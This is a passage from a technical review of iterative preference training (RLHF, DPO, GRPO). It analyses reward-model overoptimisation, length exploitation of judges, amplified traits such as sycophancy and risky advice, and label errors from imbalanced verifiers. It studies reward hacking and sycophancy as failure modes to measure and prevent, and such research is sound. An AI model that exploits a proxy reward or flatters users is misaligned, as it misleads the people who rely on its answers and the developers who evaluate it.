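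Combining the reward models themselves helped less. The researchers tried averaging the scores of all the models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single network. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging scores or weights did no better than using the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both did substantially better, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling the data. Both of these methods require running every reward model so far during policy training, which means four models by round four.

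Ideally, the loop would reach a reward model that stays the same when developers optimise a policy against it, collect new comparisons and retrain. Wolf and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, a term from research on predictions that change what they predict. A theorem guarantees that retraining converges to a stable model, but it requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. RLHF generally violates this condition. With β = 0.0001, a reward gap of 0.01 in favour of "408" multiplies its odds in the optimal policy by e¹⁰⁰, and a gap of 0.01 against it divides them by the same factor. A tiny correction to the reward can therefore switch the optimal policy from one answer to another, although a policy trained for 6,000 steps would not change so abruptly.

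### Starting from an overoptimised policy

Policy training was most reliable when each round started from the initial model. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policies overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered. Their average gold score didn't exceed zero in the third or fourth round.

The reward models for the first group of policies learned from an equal mixture of comparisons from all rounds. A second group used the same kind of mixture but restarted from the initial model, and improved every round, so the way the data were combined doesn't explain the first group's failure to recover.

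Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. A policy that has trained for a long time writes a narrow range of responses, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces. If it has learned to answer every question with the same empty phrase, a better reward model may rate real answers higher, but the policy seldom writes any. The new comparisons are also less useful, because they may mostly pair one bad response with another. Such pairs can teach the reward model which empty phrase is less bad without showing it what a good answer looks like.

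The comparison is still somewhat biased against continued training. By the end of round four, the continued policies had trained for 24,000 steps and the restarted ones for 6,000. Each continued round also started from the previous round's final policy, after any damage had occurred. A developer who stopped each round near the peak would start the next round from a better policy, but finding that peak requires new human judgements or some other check that the policy hasn't trained against.

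An intermediate option averages the weights of two models:

next starting point = (1 − w) · previous starting point + w · latest policy

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary continuation. With smaller values, the average gold score improved steadily across rounds but stayed below the score from restarting, and the seeds that had overoptimised badly still didn't recover. Larger reward models helped this method considerably. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match restarting after more rounds, which they didn't test.

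This averaging slows the policy's movement away from the initial model but doesn't limit how far it can go. Suppose each round moves the weights one unit in the same direction and w is 0.5. The first four rounds then start 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units from the initial model, and the distance keeps growing by 0.5 each round. If the average used the initial model instead of the previous starting point, the distances would be 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and they would never exceed 1. Averaging with the initial model resembles the mixed reference discussed earlier, which also settles at a finite distance.

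These experiments clearly show overoptimisation, because the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, but they can't show how much of it comes from overfitting. Overfitting is plausible because the proxies were trained for five passes over as few as 1,000 comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues' reward models began to overfit after one or two passes. But a proxy that is too small, or trained on comparisons that omit something important, could produce the same gap between the scores. The experiments also don't measure drift in unrelated skills. They report the KL divergence from the initial model, but a large divergence doesn't show whether the model has become worse at a task such as translating French.

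### Traits that grow from round to round

Drift is easier to study if researchers choose a trait in advance and track it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave each model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or a mystical tone, then trained the models repeatedly on model outputs. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

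In the supervised experiments, each round usually restarted from the initial model and trained it to imitate the previous model's outputs. Traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, only 12 of 270 trials (4.4%) showed amplification. Small changes could remove the amplification. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples when each round used 30 or 40 new outputs, but with 26 initial examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth round.

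Roe and colleagues also repeated cases of amplification in chat models with new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repetitions that reused the first model with the trait, but in only 1 of 170 that retrained this model. Amplification is less fragile than the second figure suggests, because many retrained models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples could turn a faint trait into a pronounced one.

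Strong amplification also tended to ruin the text. One superstitious model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and some models that expressed hopelessness kept repeating the same apology. Sycophantic models remained more fluent and continued to praise dangerous plans.

The DPO experiments gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs in which the latest model's response was always chosen and the initial model's response was always rejected. When each round continued from the last checkpoint, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew under a wide range of settings, and in some runs they became extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment, here a tendency to give risky advice, barely grew.

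The growth almost disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model. The one exception used a constant learning rate with 600 pairs per round, but its score stopped rising after the second round.

Reliable growth required DPO pairs as well as continuing from the last checkpoint. In a separate test, Roe and colleagues trained one model continuously on its own documents without preference pairs and found no significant amplification. For hopelessness in chat models, continued supervised training reproduced the growth in 16 of 30 repetitions with the original first model, and restarted training did so in 20 of 30.

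### Why the pairing rule amplifies traits

No judge in the DPO experiments preferred superstition to good sense. The growth comes from the rule that formed the pairs. Let π_0 be the initial model and π_t the latest one, and suppose that a pair contains responses a and b. The probability that a is the chosen response is the probability that a came from π_t and b from π_0, compared with the reverse:

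P(a chosen) = π_t(a)π_0(b) / [π_t(a)π_0(b) + π_t(b)π_0(a)]

= σ( log(π_t(a)/π_0(a)) − log(π_t(b)/π_0(b)) )

This is exactly a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward is log(π_t/π_0). A response gets a high reward if it has become more common since the start of the experiment, regardless of its quality. If a model starts using the phrase "your golden thread" more often, the next round trains it to use the phrase even more.

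In SPIN, such pressure fades as the model comes to match its dataset. Under Roe and colleagues' rule, the rejected responses come from a fixed model, so the pressure grows as the policy moves away from that model. An ordinary preference loop takes both responses from the current policy. If its judges are indifferent to a trait, the trait is equally common among chosen and rejected responses, so the labels create no direct pressure in either direction. Roe and colleagues' rule represents the special case in which users consistently prefer whatever the newest model writes.

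Substituting this reward into the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives one result for each way of starting the next round:

continue: π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · (π_t(y)/π_0(y))^(1/β)

restart: π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_0(y) · (π_t(y)/π_0(y))^(1/β)

The reference policy is the model that starts the round, so continuing and restarting use different reference policies. If the log-odds of a trait have moved a distance d from their initial value, continuing multiplies d by 1 + 1/β, while restarting multiplies it by 1/β. At β = 0.1, the factors are 11 and 10. Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, so training to the optimum would make the trait grow in both cases. The optimum therefore can't explain why restarting stopped the growth.

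A better explanation is that each round was short. In the main experiments, a round used each of 40 to 160 pairs once, in batches of two, which gives only 20 to 80 updates. Suppose the initial model shows a trait in a share p_0 of its responses and the latest model shows it in a share p_t. The trait appears only in the chosen response with probability p_t(1 − p_0), and only in the rejected one with probability (1 − p_t)p_0. The difference is p_t − p_0. For a short round of plain gradient descent, the log-odds of the trait therefore rise by about

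k · (p_t − p_0)

where k depends on the amount of training. A continued round adds this to the latest model's log-odds, and a restarted round adds it to the initial model's. The table shows what happens if the trait starts at 10%, the first training stage raises it to 20%, and k = 4:

| Round | Continue from the latest model | Restart from the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 20% | 20% |
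| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 73% | 11% |
| 4 | 97% | 10% |

With the same short round, the trait grows in one column and decays in the other. A restarted round can't reproduce the 20% it learned from unless k is at least 8. With more training than that, the trait grows in the restarted model too, until it is too common to rise further. This fits the one exception, which had a larger dataset and a learning rate that didn't decline. The calculation is only a sketch, because a language model has many parameters and the experiments used an optimiser that rescales gradients.

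Roe and colleagues conclude that restarting eliminates amplification. Given this calculation, that conclusion should be limited to short rounds, because a developer who restarted each time but trained to convergence on the same kind of pairs could still see the trait grow.

In another version of the experiment, the rejected responses came from the model two rounds back instead of the initial model, and the trait again grew reliably. As long as each model shows slightly more of the trait than the one before it, the pairs favour a further increase.

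Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a response. In most runs it rose along with the trait, so the models were expressing superstition in more ways rather than collapsing onto a few responses. It dropped sharply only in the three runs where the text became incoherent, all of which combined a small β with many pairs. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in the other runs, but sentences became much shorter by the fourth round, so a developer who tracked only coherence could miss the change.

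This is drift in a broad sense, because the model's behaviour changed even though the trait was not a labelling criterion. Repeated passes over the same examples can't be the cause, since each pair appeared once. Overoptimisation is hard to define here because the experiment has no true objective to compare a proxy with. The trait score comes from one judge and 12 questions, so it is better evidence for large changes than for small ones.

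### Longer answers

In loops with an ordinary judge, the trait that most often grows is length. *AIPO* traces part of the problem to the use of the model's own responses. Its experiments compared single rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with a small ranking model called PairRM picking the chosen and rejected responses. They report win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo is both the judge and the opponent:

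| Source of the responses | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 16.4% | 20.8% | 1,623 |
| The model itself | 25.2% | 23.7% | 2,198 |

Using the model's own responses raised the win rate by 8.8 points, but only 2.9 points remained after correcting for length. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the judge's preference for longer answers. Further rounds made the responses longer still.

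PairRM doesn't seem to favour length in every setting. When it replaced GPT-4 as the judge of the other models' responses, the trained model's answers became slightly shorter, possibly because those responses differed so much in quality that a small bias rarely changed which one won. The model's own responses were much more alike. Its chosen and rejected responses had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the other models' responses, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. When two answers are almost equally good, even a slight preference for length can determine which is labelled better.

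*AIPO* instead proposes that DPO overestimates the gradient when two responses are similar and the model already gives both a high probability. This explanation is less convincing, at least for the start of a round. The margin is zero for every pair at that point, so DPO gives similar and dissimilar pairs the same weight, and the gradients of two similar responses partly cancel.

The remedy in the paper changes the target margin for each pair. Write s for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under either the policy or the reference. DPO trains on β(s_policy − s_ref), and the new loss uses

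β(s_policy − (1 + α)s_ref)

with α above zero. If the reference already considers the chosen response more likely, the loss demands a larger margin. If it considers the rejected response more likely, the loss demands a smaller one. Longer responses usually have lower total log-probabilities, so the change tends to give less weight to pairs in which the longer response won. The full method also adds the log-likelihood term that Pang and colleagues used.

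Over several rounds, this produced much shorter answers than SimPO, a method that drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. SimPO's averaging is meant to control length, but its responses quickly got longer and its benchmark scores quickly rose. Correcting for length in the loss doesn't prevent a judge from choosing longer answers in the next batch of pairs.

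The length results look like overoptimisation, with the policy exploiting length. But the experiments have no gold score, and the final judge is another model with its own biases. The length correction reveals only exploitation of length, so other kinds could go undetected. The comparisons with other methods use whichever round scored highest on Arena-Hard, one of the reported benchmarks, so they don't show how a developer would fare when choosing a stopping point without seeing the test results.

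### Whether the gains continue

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) compared four preference losses over three rounds. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and split the prompts into three sets, one for each round. The model generated several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair.

Besides DPO and SimPO, they tested XPO, which adds a fine-tuning term with its sign reversed, and their own method, POWER-DL. POWER-DL averages log-probabilities over length, adds a term that favours the chosen response, and moves untrustworthy labels towards the model's own predictions, much as Iterative Data Smoothing does. The initial model had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 33.4% and an Arena-Hard win rate of 23.0%. The results after each round were:

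| Method | AlpacaEval, rounds 1 to 3 | Arena-Hard, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0%, 42.2%, 42.4% | 31.6%, 37.8%, 38.8% |
| XPO | 41.0%, 41.3%, 42.4% | 32.6%, 36.3%, 35.7% |
| SimPO | 38.9%, 41.2%, 42.0% | 28.7%, 28.9%, 32.6% |
| POWER-DL | 41.4%, 43.5%, 46.6% | 34.4%, 39.8%, 42.1% |

The first round brought the largest gain in nearly every case. DPO's gains on AlpacaEval shrank from 6.6 points in the first round to 2.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The other methods' gains shrank less steadily. POWER-DL gained more on AlpacaEval in the third round than in the second, SimPO did the same on Arena-Hard, and XPO's Arena-Hard score fell slightly in the final round.

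That fall is too small to count as evidence of damage. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, and if each is an independent win or loss, a score near 36% has a standard error of about two points. The table also gives results from only one run per method and round.

The same paper makes it possible to ask whether splitting the work into rounds helped at all. In another experiment, Rashidinejad and Tian trained the same initial model in a single round on the full set of prompts:

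| Method | AlpacaEval, one round | AlpacaEval, three rounds | Arena-Hard, one round | Arena-Hard, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 42.4% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 43.2% | 42.0% | 26.8% | 32.6% |
| POWER-DL | 49.0% | 46.6% | 41.5% | 42.1% |

One round scored higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval for all three methods. Three rounds scored higher on Arena-Hard, but the margin was clear only for SimPO. These results support repeated rounds less strongly than the earlier ones from *AIPO* and from Pang and colleagues. The two experiments may have differed in their tuning and in the number of passes over the data, so the comparison doesn't show that repeated rounds are useless. Still, a score that rises from round to round doesn't prove that the loop beats a single large round.

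Flattening has several possible causes. The model may be near the limit of what its judge can recognise, its samples may have become too similar, or it may have overfitted earlier pairs. Rashidinejad and Tian designed POWER-DL to reduce the overfitting that occurs when, by chance, a bad response wins a rare comparison or a good one loses. Its larger third-round gain on AlpacaEval is consistent with less overfitting, but the benchmarks measure only the finished model. They don't compare the model's performance on training pairs and new pairs, or track the reward that the loop optimised.

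### Restarting or continuing

The results of Wolf and colleagues and of Roe and colleagues both favour restarting. After a restart, a policy that has learned to exploit its reward or exaggerate a trait passes on only its data. Wolf and colleagues' best loop discarded the damaged policies but kept comparisons of their responses, which trained the next reward model to penalise similar ones. Bai and colleagues' iterated RLHF had the same structure.

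Restarting with a new policy doesn't help if the data still contain the same bias. If judges favour long answers in every round, a pooled dataset will contain more and more comparisons that favour them, and a new policy will learn the preference again. The same is true of the pairing rule in the trait experiments, given enough training per round.

Improvements can accumulate when each round continues from the latest model. Pang and colleagues' loop did this and improved on GSM8K in all four rounds. Its rewards came from known answers, so the policy had fewer errors to exploit than one trained against a 70-million-parameter proxy. Continuing also lets a model build on new skills, which matters most when right answers are rare at first.

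Because T continued rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/T, a restarted policy could in principle be optimised as far as a continued one, using a weaker penalty and longer training. But this would take more training in total. Suppose each continued round takes one unit of training and a restarted policy has to repeat all the earlier work to catch up. Four continued rounds then take 4 units, and four restarted ones take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Wolf and colleagues kept every round at 6,000 steps, so their restarted policies could not build on earlier training, and they acknowledge that restarting limits what further optimisation could achieve.

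The reliability of the reward is probably the best guide to whether to continue training the current policy or restart. When a program checks final answers and new test problems confirm the improvement, continuing carries a moderate risk and avoids repeating much of the training. When a learned reward model or a group of users supplies the labels, the evidence favours restarting with pooled comparisons. A developer who continues anyway can keep every checkpoint and return to an earlier one if an independent judge finds a decline. This is safer than relying on the next round to repair the policy, because the overoptimised policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments didn't recover even with new reward models.

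Neither study separates the effects of the starting weights and the reference policy, because both changed the two together. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was so weak that the starting weights probably mattered more. In the DPO experiments, the reference may matter, since a fixed one would retain the margin from earlier rounds and reduce the gradient on pairs that the policy already separates. A loop that continued from the latest weights but kept the initial model as its reference would test whether it does. If traits stopped growing in that loop, developers could keep much of the cumulative improvement without starting again each round.

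## When an imbalance between good and bad outputs causes overfitting

Whether a loop restarts or continues, its later rounds sample from a better model, so they produce fewer wrong answers to learn from. People usually call this class imbalance, but the term covers four different things, and not all of them harm training with a pairwise loss.

| Imbalance | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
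| Pass rate | 95% of the responses to a prompt are right | How many wrong responses the samples contain |
| Reuse | One wrong response is in seven pairs, and each right one is in one | How much training each response gets |
| Prompt coverage | Only 337 of 1,000 prompts yield pairs | Which prompts the model trains on |
| Unpaired labels | 9,500 single responses have the label "good" and 500 have the label "bad" | Where the loss draws the line between good and bad |

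### Why the pass rate doesn't bias a paired loss

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 8,000 single responses, 95% of them right. A classifier that labels every response "right" is 95% accurate without learning anything about arithmetic. If it is a logistic regression, its constant term alone will settle at log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so it is biased heavily towards "right" from the start.

In a paired loss, every pair holds one chosen and one rejected response, and anything added to both rewards cancels. The loss therefore has no constant term that an imbalance between good and bad outputs could distort. A model that can't distinguish correct from incorrect responses ranks half the pairs correctly and has a loss of log 2, whether the pass rate is 50% or 99%.

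This remains true when some labels are wrong. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

Suppose a checker gives the wrong label with probability e, at random, and marks a share G of all responses good and a share B bad. A response that is really good then has

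π_w / π_l = [(1 − e)/e] · (B/G)

and one that is really bad has

π_w / π_l = [e/(1 − e)] · (B/G)

The pass rate enters only through B/G, which is the same for every response to the prompt, so normalising removes it. The reward gap between good and bad responses is 2 log((1 − e)/e). With an error rate e of 2%, the gap is 7.8 at any pass rate.

With unlimited data and random errors, an unequal pass rate doesn't change DPO's target policy. When data is limited, the harm comes from having too few distinct examples of the minority class in a round.

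Losses that use unpaired labels (KTO, discussed later, is the best known) don't have this protection. They compare each response's reward with a shared reference point, which in binary classifier optimisation (BCO) is the average reward in the batch. If good responses average 2 and bad ones −2, the reference point is 0 when there are equal numbers of each. With 95% good responses it rises to 1.8, just below the reward of a typical good response. The method in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) keeps a separate running average for each class and uses the midpoint between them as the reference point, which in this example stays at 0 whatever the counts. This stops the imbalance from shifting the reference point, but the model still has only a few bad examples to learn from.

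### How many prompts yield pairs

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, all N samples are right with probability p^N and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the prompt is mixed, and can yield a pair, is what remains:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for its group of samples. GRPO therefore also learns nothing from a group in which every response has the same reward.

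The table applies the formula to 1,000 prompts with eight samples each, assuming that every prompt has the same pass rate:

| Pass rate | Mixed prompts | Expected bad responses | Mixed prompts with exactly one bad response | Expected pairs, using all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 992 | 4,000 | 3% | 14,000 |
| 95% | 337 | 400 | 83% | 2,660 |
| 99% | 77 | 80 | 97% | 554 |

A successful loop moves down this table as its pass rate rises, from 4,000 bad responses in the first round to 80 in a later one. If each round trains on 4,000 pairs, each bad response appears in an average of one pair at a pass rate of 50%, 10 at 95% and 50 at 99%. The shrinking set of pairs in Pang and colleagues' ARC loop was an early sign of this decline in bad responses.

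Li and colleagues recorded the same process in a GRPO run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with eight samples for each of 256 prompts per step. Early on, the share of groups with no right answer peaked at nearly 95%. After 600 steps, the share with no wrong answer rose to 40%. By step 1,000, only about 20% of the samples contributed to the gradient and around 20% of the groups still had no right answer, so the run was losing both easy and hard prompts. These late figures don't add up to 100%, probably because they are rough readings of fluctuating curves.

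Taking more samples per prompt is of limited help when the pass rate is high, because failing responses are rare. If p is the pass rate, the expected number of samples needed to see both a passing and a failing response is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1, which is 3 at a pass rate of 50%, about 20 at 95% and about 100 at 99%. At a 99% pass rate, a developer needs about 230 samples to have a 90% chance of seeing both.

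Another option is to sample more prompts. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system, reports that the number of prompts with only right answers kept rising during training. The system therefore keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed prompts. At a pass rate of 99%, collecting the same number of mixed prompts would take about 13 times as many samples as at 50%. In practice, *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that filling each batch took up to three to nine times as many. If the extra prompts are new, this solves the shortage, because each brings its own wrong answers. If the developer has only the original 1,000 prompts, the system will keep returning to the few that the model still gets wrong.

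### When pass rates differ between prompts

Real prompts vary in difficulty, and an average pass rate can hide most of what matters. The three sets below each contain 1,000 prompts with an average pass rate of 95%, so each gives about 400 bad responses from 8,000 samples:

| Pass rates | Mixed prompts | Bad responses per mixed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts at 95% | 337 | 1.2 |
| 900 prompts at 100% and 100 at 50% | 99 | 4.0 |
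| 950 prompts at 100% and 50 at 0% | 0 | none |

P(mixed) is a concave function of p, so for a given average pass rate, the expected number of mixed prompts is highest when every prompt has the same pass rate. The figures of 337 and 77 are therefore upper limits on the expected number at those averages.

A spread also changes what the model is likely to overfit to. In the middle row, each mixed prompt has about four wrong responses, so no response needs much reuse. But all the training data comes from 99 prompts, and the model may memorise the answers to those prompts instead of learning to multiply.

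The prompts that survive are mostly of middling difficulty. Li and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of 1,000 maths problems and concluded that eight samples are typically enough to include both correct and incorrect responses only when the pass rate is between about 10% and 90%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) also criticises discarding uniform groups, and argues that it may limit improvement at the edge of a model's abilities. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one makes the skew worse, because a prompt with a 50% pass rate supplies 25 times as many pairs on average as one at 99%. Prompts at 99% need little more training, but those at 1% need the most and supply equally few pairs.

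### When the same response is in many pairs

Suppose a prompt has seven right responses and one wrong one, "398". If every right response is paired with the wrong one, "398" is the rejected response in all seven pairs. In one pass over the data (an epoch), the model trains on "398" seven times and on each right response once. After five epochs, it has trained on "398" 35 times.

At the start of a round, every DPO pair pushes its rejected response down equally hard, so the response answering "398" gets seven times the push it would get from a single pair. The seven pairs contain seven different right responses but only one wrong one. The model could lower the loss by learning that 17 × 24 isn't 398. It could also do so by learning that responses beginning "Let me work this out" are bad, if the wrong response happened to begin that way.

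To estimate how many such accidents a dataset allows, we can assume there are 10,000 incidental features, such as an opening phrase or a bulleted list, each present in half of all responses regardless of whether they are right. A feature is uncontradicted if it gives the wrong prediction in none of the pairs. For example, "begins with 'Let me'" is uncontradicted as a sign of badness if no pair has that opening only in the chosen response. A Bradley-Terry fit can keep increasing the weight on such a feature without any pair pushing the weight back down.

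With one right partner for each wrong response, a pair fails to contradict a given feature with probability 3/4. With seven partners, all seven pairs fail to contradict it with probability 1/2 + 1/256, since the feature must either be present in the wrong response or absent from all eight. Counting features in both directions, as signs of good and of bad, gives these expected numbers:

| Distinct wrong responses, one per prompt | One right partner each | Seven right partners each |
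|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 21 |
| 20 | 63 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.2 | almost none |

Reusing wrong responses with new partners helps because it removes most of the misleading features. But even with unlimited partners, each new wrong response at best halves the number of misleading features left, so the number of distinct wrong responses limits how many can be removed. Repeating the same seven pairs for another epoch removes no misleading features and gives the model more time to rely on them.

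The table understates the difficulty because a network can combine features. If it has at least as many independent features as there are pairs, some weighted sum of those features will fit any set of labels, including random labels. Forty wrong responses may rule out every individual misleading feature and still leave many misleading combinations.

Distinct responses also have to differ in content. Eighty differently worded responses that all fail to carry the same digit contain only one kind of mistake. Training on them is enough if the model makes no other kind, but it does little to correct other mistakes.

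### How label errors collect in the minority class

A checker with a 2% error rate sounds reliable. Whether it is depends on the pass rate. The share of responses marked bad that are really good is

p·e / [p·e + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

If a grader mislabels 2% of good responses and 2% of bad ones, the share of responses marked bad that are actually good is 2% at a pass rate of 50%, 28% at 95%, and 67% at 99%. When nearly all responses are good, even rare mistakes about them can outnumber the bad responses. If the error rate equals the failure rate, half of the responses marked bad are good.

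In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with a pass rate of 99%, the checker marks about 237 of the 8,000 samples as bad, but 158 of those are good. As a result, about 214 prompts appear to be mixed, when only 77 are. A developer who looks only at the number of pairs would think this round had plenty of data, but in about two thirds of the pairs both responses are right.

According to the earlier formula, DPO should still end up with the correct policy even though most of its rejected responses are right, because the checker's random errors on right responses cancel out. A right response that the checker rejects in one pair is much like the right responses it accepts in others, so with enough data, pairs of two right responses don't favour any particular kind of response. In a small round, the errors don't cancel. The model trains repeatedly on 158 random mistakes and learns to treat anything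 those rejected responses happen to share as a sign of a bad response.

The checker's errors are also seldom random. Suppose it always rejects correct answers written in an unexpected format, such as "4.08 × 10²", and 2% of right answers use this format. When 50% of responses are right, these answers make up 2% of the rejected responses, and most of the training concerns real mistakes. When 99% are right, they make up two thirds of the rejected responses, and the round mainly trains the model to avoid scientific notation. Collecting more samples won't help if the same checker grades them.

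### When good outputs are rare

The formulas are symmetrical, so a pass rate of 1% gives the same 77 mixed prompts, and if 2% of labels are wrong at random, two thirds of the responses marked good are really bad. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an extreme case from training a model of about 1 billion parameters on GSM8K. With no examples in the prompt, the model was right 0.08% of the time, so all eight answers in a group were wrong with probability 0.994. Only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a planned run would have been useful. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the pass rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then contained both right and wrong answers.

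When good responses are rare, the policy has to move much further from the reference than when bad responses are rare, with equally few examples to learn from. A model that rarely gives bad responses already does nearly the right thing. Removing a wrong answer that has a probability of 1% takes a KL divergence of only 0.01 from the reference, while raising a right answer from 1% to 50% takes at least 1.6.

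The chosen responses seem to matter more than the rejected ones. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. This suggests that a shortage of good responses does more harm than a shortage of bad ones. Rejected responses still seem to be useful, since training on the chosen responses alone gave much lower accuracy than training on both in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

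Label errors behave differently too. A program that compares final answers seldom rejects a right one, but it passes every lucky guess. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, argue that lucky guesses are most common among problems that the model solves only after many attempts. They sampled up to eight responses per problem from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and grouped the problems by how many samples it took to get both a pass and a fail. Three people with mathematics PhDs then checked 100 passing responses from each group for sound reasoning as well as a correct answer:

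| Samples needed | Passing responses that were unsound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 or 4 | 35% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% |

With 100 responses per group, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the rise from 28% to 49% is clear, but the first increase might be due to chance. Two language models judged larger samples and gave much lower rates, with the same upward trend. Rao and colleagues also prove that the unsound share approaches 100% as the number of attempts a problem needs increases. The proof assumes that lucky guesses are equally likely on every problem, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

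It is less certain that these errors harm training. Rao and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different numbers of samples per problem. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 21.7% with two samples and 20.7% with 16, although 16 samples gave three times as many pairs. With 16 samples, accuracy also fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. They call this fall classic overfitting, but they didn't compare training responses with new ones, so it could have another cause. When they limited every run to 5,000 pairs, accuracy was 21.3% with two samples and 21.4% with 16, so their figures don't show the decline they describe at 16 samples. If the pairs that took more sampling to find were much worse, accuracy should have been lower with 16 samples in this comparison.

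Rao and colleagues also replaced the stored answers to 20% of the problems with "0". At least one response matched a false answer in 28.1% of cases with 16 samples and 4.3% with two. Yet after four rounds, the run with 16 samples was at 19.1%, while the run with two had collapsed to 12.7%. They blame the collapse on a shortage of pairs, but the false answers had reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

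*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also argues that, in reinforcement learning, keeping only mixed groups makes a model avoid wrong answers instead of strengthening rare right ones, but this doesn't follow from its calculation, which is correct. At a pass rate of 1% with eight samples, a right response is almost always in a mixed group, but a wrong one is in a mixed group only 7% of the time. Discarding the other groups therefore multiplies the average push on a wrong response by about 15 and leaves the average push on a right one unchanged. However, GRPO's upward and downward pushes have the same total size within each remaining group, so a single right response gets as large a push as the seven wrong ones combined, with or without the filter. A greater concern is that half of the training signal comes from that one response, which might be a lucky guess.

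### When an imbalance is harmless

The number of distinct examples in the minority class matters much more than the ratio of good to bad responses. If a developer samples eight responses to each of 100,000 prompts at a pass rate of 99%, the round will have about 8,000 bad responses from 7,700 mixed prompts. This is as lopsided as a round can reasonably get, but it has twice as many bad responses as the balanced round of 1,000 prompts, and they come from nearly eight times as many prompts.

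Reuse of bad responses also has to stay low. Pairing a bad response with several good ones is fine, and training for a single epoch on such pairs carries a moderate risk of overfitting. The risk is much larger when a fixed quota of pairs is filled from 80 bad responses. The obvious precaution is to update less in later rounds, since a round with a fiftieth as many bad responses can't support the same amount of training.

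Label errors must be rare relative to the size of the minority class, which is a stricter standard than high overall accuracy. If 99% of responses pass, the checker can wrongly reject only one response in 10,000 to keep errors to about 1% of the responses marked bad. Reading 50 rejected responses by hand is a quick check, because a share of wrong labels as high as 67% would be obvious in a sample of that size.

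These conditions depend on each other. Random label errors average out over thousands of distinct examples, so only systematic errors remain a problem. If the checker is perfect and the model makes only one kind of mistake, a few dozen examples may be enough.

### A held-out test

Zhu and colleagues measure overfitting by the population loss, the average loss over all comparisons the sampling process could produce. A developer can estimate it with new samples, but has to split the data by prompt, so that all pairs from a prompt go into the same set. If the developer instead splits the pairs at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, the seven pairs containing "398" end up spread across both sets 79% of the time, and a model that has memorised "398" will pass the test.

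The test could work as follows:

1. Before the round, set aside a fifth of all prompts, including those that aren't mixed.
2. Train on the rest, and save the policy that wrote the training samples.
3. Use the saved policy to write new responses to both the training prompts and the held-out ones, and label them with a more careful check than the one used in training.
4. Measure how often the trained model's implicit reward ranks a good response above a bad one, for the training pairs and for new pairs from each set of prompts.

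The new samples have to come from the saved policy because the trained model may make different mistakes, and a lower score could then reflect the change in samples rather than memorisation. If the model ranks the training pairs well but does badly on new responses to the same prompts, it has memorised responses. If it does well on the new responses but badly on the held-out prompts, it has memorised details specific to the training prompts.

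A developer can test which class a model has memorised by replacing one response in each training pair with a new one. Suppose bad responses are the minority. Using the training prompts, the developer builds one set of pairs from the bad responses in the training data and new good ones, and a second set from new bad responses and the good ones in the training data. A model that has memorised the bad responses will rank the first set correctly and make many mistakes on the second.

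The number of samples needed depends on how rare the minority class is. At a pass rate of 99%, finding 100 new bad responses takes about 10,000 samples. An accuracy of 90% measured on 100 distinct bad responses has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

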